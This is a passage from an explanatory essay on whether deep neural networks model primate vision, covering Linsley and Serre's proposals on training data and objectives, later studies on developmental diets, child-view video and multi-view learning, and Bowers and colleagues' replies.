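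Linsley, Feng and Serre gave a reason in 2025. Hand-designed recurrent networks are hard to train at large scale, and a less constrained network might learn the same strategies on its own given the right data and objective. This is a conjecture, and they find it hard to imagine how certain features of the brain, such as topography (the orderly layout of neurons across the cortex) and noise in neurons' activity, could emerge unless researchers build them in.

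The commentary overstates the disagreement when it says that Bowers and colleagues blame architecture, since their recommendations include changes to training. The claim has some basis in their conclusion from the experiment with the frozen network. But in their response they say they are pursuing both routes, adding biological constraints to networks in some projects and changing the training environment in others.

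### Comparisons across many networks

Linsley, Feng and Serre also looked for the cause by testing which properties of the hundreds of existing networks in their library go with a better match to people or monkeys. They split the networks into two groups at the accuracy beyond which alignment starts to fall, then used analysis of variance to estimate how much each design choice contributed to alignment within each group. The choices included whether a network was convolutional or a transformer, how many layers and parameters it had, the size of its input, and whether it had trained on ImageNet alone or also on much larger collections of images or of images with text.

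Among the less accurate networks, those that had trained on more data and scored higher on ImageNet also predicted IT neurons better. No design choice explained why some of the more accurate networks predicted these neurons better than others. For the ClickMe maps, too, the influence of data and training routines disappeared in the more accurate group.

This is some evidence against both diagnoses, since neither the type of architecture nor the amount and variety of data made a detectable difference among the best networks. It doesn't refute either, because the analysis covered only the design choices that engineers usually make. Every network in the library had trained on ImageNet at some stage, and the design choices analyzed did not include feedback connections or how closely the data resembled an animal's experience.

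Colin Conwell and colleagues (2024) made more controlled comparisons in *A large-scale examination of inductive biases*. From 224 networks, they selected sets that differed mainly in one respect and compared how well the networks predicted scans of people's brains. Convolutional networks and transformers did about equally well, as did networks with different objectives. The images a network had trained on, or its visual diet, made the largest and most consistent difference.

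This is better evidence for blaming data than the harmonizer provides, because it does not depend on giving networks the human answers. It offers less support for blaming objectives. It also relies on prediction, and Conwell and colleagues suspect that the usual ways of fitting networks to brain data are too flexible, since networks with clearly different internal representations scored about the same. That flexibility could hide real effects of architecture. A more decisive experiment would train feedforward and recurrent networks, each with and without the ClickMe maps, and give all four the same controlled tests.

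## The proposed remedy and Bowers and colleagues' response

Linsley and Serre want future models of vision to learn to use the hare's head without human maps such as ClickMe's, from the kind of input an animal gets and with an objective an animal might plausibly have. The neural harmonizer only demonstrates that DNNs can learn human-like strategies, and the remedy has yet to be built. Success without human maps would also be better evidence about the cause.

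### Data: moving and stereo images

The obvious source of natural input is a camera on a child's head. In the SAYCam project, three children wore one for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months. This produced 472 hours of video, according to *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025). At ten waking hours a day, that is less than seven weeks of one child's life. Linsley and Serre suspect that networks trained on first-person video had shown so little benefit because the datasets were so small.

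Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) offer another possible explanation in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*. They note that standard methods do much worse on children's video than on ImageNet, and suggest that camera motion, blur, hidden objects and the small variety of places may be the cause. More hours from the same few homes would not fix these problems.

Linsley and Serre propose to get around the shortage by generating the data with neural radiance fields. Someone photographs a scene from many positions and trains a network on those photographs alone. The network then gives a colour and a density for any point in the scene and any viewing direction. To make a picture from a new position, a program follows a line from the camera through each pixel and adds up the colours along it, with dense points hiding whatever lies behind them. Two virtual cameras a few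 centimetres apart produce a stereo pair, and a moving camera produces video.

Linsley and Serre call such datasets "infinitely scalable" and suggest combining them with touch and language. Each reconstruction can provide unlimited views of its scene, but every new scene needs its own photographs. In the basic method nothing in the scene moves, so even a million views of a kitchen would not show anyone cooking.

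### Objectives: slowness and prediction

Linsley and Serre name two promising objectives, neither of which needs labels. The first, slow feature analysis, looks for features of the input that change as slowly as possible. If y(t) is a unit's output at time t, and angle brackets mean an average over time, training does the following:

minimize ⟨(dy/dt)²⟩, subject to ⟨y⟩ = 0 and ⟨y²⟩ = 1

The two conditions rule out the trivial solution, a unit whose output never changes. When a hare runs across a field, the brightness of any one pixel changes many times a second, while the hare stays in view for several seconds. A unit that signals the hare's presence therefore scores better on slowness than one that follows a pixel's brightness. But the grass stays in view at least as long as the hare, so slowness alone could favour the shortcut that Linsley and Serre want to remove. Slowness would favour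 the hare more clearly if the camera followed the animal, as a person's eyes do.

The second objective, predictive coding, trains a network to predict its next input and uses the errors to improve its predictions. Suppose a ball rolls behind a chair. To predict the frame in which the ball reappears, the network has to retain some information about the ball's position and speed while the ball is hidden.

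### Later tests of the data

The cleanest test of data alone comes from Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*. Newborns have blurred sight with little contrast or colour, and all three improve over years. Lu and colleagues fitted curves to decades of measurements of people from birth to age 25. They then degraded the training photographs to suit the network's simulated age, which advanced by a fixed number of months with each pass through the data. For contrast, they split each image into its spatial frequencies (coarse and fine patterns of light and dark) and deleted every component weaker than a threshold:

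threshold = P × β × (1 − C) ÷ max(t/λ, 1)

P is the power of the strongest component in the image, and C is people's contrast sensitivity at t months of age, on a scale from 0 to 1. The constants β and λ set how severe the early restriction is and how quickly it lifts.

The main networks still learned to name objects from labels, so only the data changed. This isolates the effect of the data from that of the objective, which the harmonizer experiments could not do. After ordinary training on ecoset, a set of 1.5 million photographs, a ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 0.34, meaning that it classified by shape in 34 percent of its shape-or-texture decisions about images like the cat with elephant skin. The developmental diet raised this to 0.90, against about 0.96 for adults. A milder version reached 0.70 and was two percentage points more accurate than the ordinary network. Contrast mattered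 most, since in a separate comparison restricting it gave a shape bias of 0.73, while blur alone gave only 0.41.

Lu and colleagues chose their settings partly by looking at shape bias, so the 0.90 is partly due to tuning. But the same settings also worked on ImageNet without adjustment, and a compromise version raised shape bias in eight other architectures, including transformers. Burgert and colleagues' doubts about the cat-elephant test apply here too. They apply less to a second test, which uses scenes whose layout forms an abstract shape that people recognize easily. The ordinary ResNet-50 identified the shape 8.71 percent of the time and the strongest developmental version 36.21 percent, which is a large gain but still far from effortless recognition.

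These results are good evidence that ordinary training data cause much of the preference for texture. They support only part of the proposal, because the images were static photographs from standard datasets. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) adds smoothly changing video and self-supervised learning, in which the training signal comes from the images instead of labels. It reports greater robustness to corrupted images and signs of development consistent with biological vision.

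### A predictive objective on children's video

Aw and colleagues tested child-view video and a predictive objective together. They used 868 hours of video from BabyView, the largest collection of infants' first-person video according to *EgoBabyVLM* (2026). Their network receives one complete frame and a random 10 percent of the patches from a second frame, taken 150 to 450 milliseconds later. It learns to predict the rest of the second frame by minimizing squared error. Since the first frame already shows what everything looks like, the patches mostly carry information about motion.

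Once the network is trained, the researchers probe it by altering its input. To find an object, they shift a small patch of the object and see which other pixels move in the network's prediction. The network marked out objects about as well as some systems trained with human labels, and it identified the farther of two points with over 90 percent accuracy.

Training on 132 hours from a single child worked about as well on most tasks, which counts against Linsley and Serre's suspicion that earlier efforts failed for lack of scale. The training objective seems to have mattered more, since the network did substantially worse on the same videos when Aw and colleagues hid patches equally in both frames. Besides learning, Aw and colleagues also credit the procedures for querying the network, which they think of as built-in structure that evolution might have supplied in people. They argue that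 such structure is the right design when data are limited.

The evidence on human likeness is weaker. Aw and colleagues measured how well networks predicted responses in the higher visual areas of people and monkeys, and how much the scores fell when BabyView replaced the usual training data. Scores fell by 1.5 to 2.1 percent for two sizes of their network and by 10.4 percent for V-JEPA2, another network that learns by predicting video. Training on children's video thus did little harm to the match with the brain, but did not improve it. Because the measure is based on prediction, Bowers and colleagues' worry about confounds also applies. Aw and colleagues acknowledge that they lack detailed comparisons with children's behaviour, and that their work does not explain how named categories arise. Their network never learns to name objects, whereas a ClickMe map shows what identifies a named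 object, such as a hare.

### Learning from several viewpoints

The strongest behavioural result concerns three-dimensional shape. Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026), in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, studied networks that receive several images of a natural scene and learn to predict where each camera was and how far away everything is. They tested whether the networks could pick out the different object when two of three pictures showed the same object from different angles. The task's difficulty depends on how similar the objects are and how far the viewpoint changes, so it is much closer to a controlled experiment than Brain-Score is.

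On a scale from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect), a network called VGGT scored 83.0 and people scored 78.9, a difference that was not significant. DINOv2, which learns from single images, scored 28.5. VGGT uses DINOv2 as its first stage, so the gain came from what was added after that stage. VGGT had not been trained on the task, and the researchers read its answers from its confidence in matching each pair of images.

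The trials that were hard for VGGT also tended to be hard for people. Its confidence correlated with human accuracy at 0.83, and the depth of processing at which its answer settled correlated with human reaction times at 0.80. Both figures compare averages over groups of trials, which smooths out a lot of noise. After the researchers controlled for confidence, the correlation between depth and reaction time was only 0.16. They acknowledge that the same trials may be hard for people and the network even if the two don't solve them in the same way.

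This is the best support so far for the commentary's advice to use three-dimensional data. But the three other multi-view networks that Bonnen and colleagues tested fell short of human accuracy, so multi-view training alone does not guarantee it. VGGT also learned from more direct depth measurements than a child gets from two eyes. The main results do not show whether VGGT, or the networks of Aw and Lu and their colleagues, would match the ClickMe maps better than ordinary networks do.

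### What Bowers and colleagues accepted

In their response to the commentaries, Bowers and colleagues agree that researchers should train DNNs on tasks and data closer to human experience, and that new objectives such as self-supervision may help. They discuss a study in which Katherine Storrs and colleagues found that networks trained without labels reproduced human illusions of gloss, while networks trained with labels did not. Because the study was controlled, it is stronger evidence for changing the objective than a higher benchmark score would be, but Bowers and colleagues regard such successes as exceptions.

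Bowers and colleagues deny many commentators' claim that they recommended abandoning DNNs, and point out that modifying standard DNNs was the first of their four approaches.

The remaining disagreement is about how to divide research effort. Bowers and colleagues are not sure that the right tasks and data will lead DNNs to the same solutions as biological vision, and they call it "a mistake to put all our eggs in this one basket". Linsley and Serre do not rule out other work, but they consider better data and objectives for DNNs the most productive path until another class of model can rival people on visual tasks.

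### Whether a model of vision must recognize photographs

Linsley and Serre see "no viable alternatives" to DNNs because of that condition. Bowers and colleagues put explanation first and call recognizing photographs "a perk, not a barrier to entry".

They defend models such as JIM, a neural network that John Hummel, a co-author of the target article, published with Irving Biederman in 1992. JIM recognizes simple line drawings by breaking an object into solid parts, such as a cone and a brick, and representing how they are related, such as which is above the other. Units that describe the same part fire at the same time, which links each part's shape to its position. A cone on a brick therefore produces a different pattern from a brick on a cone, even though the parts are the same. This offers an explanation for why people are so sensitive to the arrangement of parts, which ordinary DNNs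 often overlook. However, most of the tests in Brain-Score cannot be run on JIM.

Bradley Love and Robert Mok make the opposing case in the same issue, writing that the most basic test of a model is whether it can do the task it is meant to explain. They compare worrying about fine distinctions from the laboratory before a model can recognize objects to worrying about the tint of a car's windows when it has no engine. They cite Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence, who in 1973 doubted that psychology's many clever experiments would ever add up to a coherent theory. Love and Mok think models that do the whole task could tie the findings together.

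They also argue that critics overlook progress with DNNs. One of their examples is a method from Love's own laboratory for reducing reliance on shortcuts like the planted pixel. The researchers first train a small, weak network. When they train the full network, they give less weight to the images that the weak network classified easily, on the theory that a very easy rule is probably a shortcut. Bowers and colleagues reply that this would fail when nearly every image contains the shortcut, as in the single-pixel study, and that the weak network could miss a complicated shortcut. The method still changes the training to reduce a failure, as Linsley and Serre would recommend.

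Neither standard is complete. Love and Mok are right that JIM leaves out a large part of the problem, because it starts from a clean drawing, and much of what vision has to do is find the edges and parts of something like a hare in long grass. But Linsley and Serre write that the power of DNNs lies in generating hypotheses about how vision works, which can then guide experiments. JIM also generates such hypotheses, so by their own account of what models are for, "no viable alternatives" is too strong, though it is fair if it means only that no other class of model recognizes photographs as well. The work on three-dimensional shape suggests that one model can take photographs as input and also be tested in fairly controlled experiments, and Bowers and colleagues want image-computable models of that kind too.

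### The programme in 2025

Linsley, Feng and Serre repeated the proposal in 2025 with more confidence in computing power. They kept neural radiance fields and added Gaussian splatting, which builds a scene from many small, soft-edged blobs. They want to use both to create synthetic childhoods, in which a network might see an object from one viewpoint after another, as an infant does. They also want networks to interact with changing environments instead of passively receiving still images. They say the earlier, smaller attempts had mixed results, a milder verdict than the commentary's, and still expect larger ones to succeed.

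Linsley and Serre also report that none of the many self-supervised objectives of recent years has produced better models of primate vision. They suspect this is because researchers designed these objectives for still images, and they propose searching systematically through possible objectives. They write that if researchers can describe the range of objectives mathematically, progress is "primarily constrained by resources rather than ideas".

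That seems too optimistic, because a search needs a score to compare objectives. If the score is the match to ClickMe maps or recorded neurons, human data still influence the network through the choice of objective, and the network could again score well for the wrong reason. Controlled experiments held back from the search would guard against this, but researchers would need ideas to choose them.

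Linsley, Feng and Serre have moved a little towards Bowers and colleagues on biology, and their programme is no longer only about data and objectives. They doubt that features such as topography and neural noise would emerge unaided, and they leave open whether to include them in the search or add them afterwards. They expect the answer to depend on what the features do for the brain.

Serre came closer still to Bowers's view in *From Prediction to Understanding* (Serre and Pavlick, 2025), an essay on foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data and then adapted to many uses. Serre and Pavlick argue that accurate prediction does not amount to explanation. Ptolemy's system of circles upon circles, for example, predicted the planets' positions well from a false theory. More recently, neural networks predicted simulated orbits accurately but failed on related physics problems,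 which suggests that they had not learned Newton's laws. Bowers and colleagues made essentially the same argument with the digital clock. Serre and Pavlick also cite a critique that Bowers co-wrote of Centaur, a model of human decisions that could make accurate predictions without information about the task.

Serre and Pavlick disagree with Bowers and colleagues about what to do next. They would start with the large predictive model, look inside it for the computations that produce its answers, and turn those into hypotheses for experiments on brains. They think even a mechanism that differs from the brain's could be useful if it leads to a good experiment. Bowers and colleagues would start with the experimental findings and accept any model that explains them.
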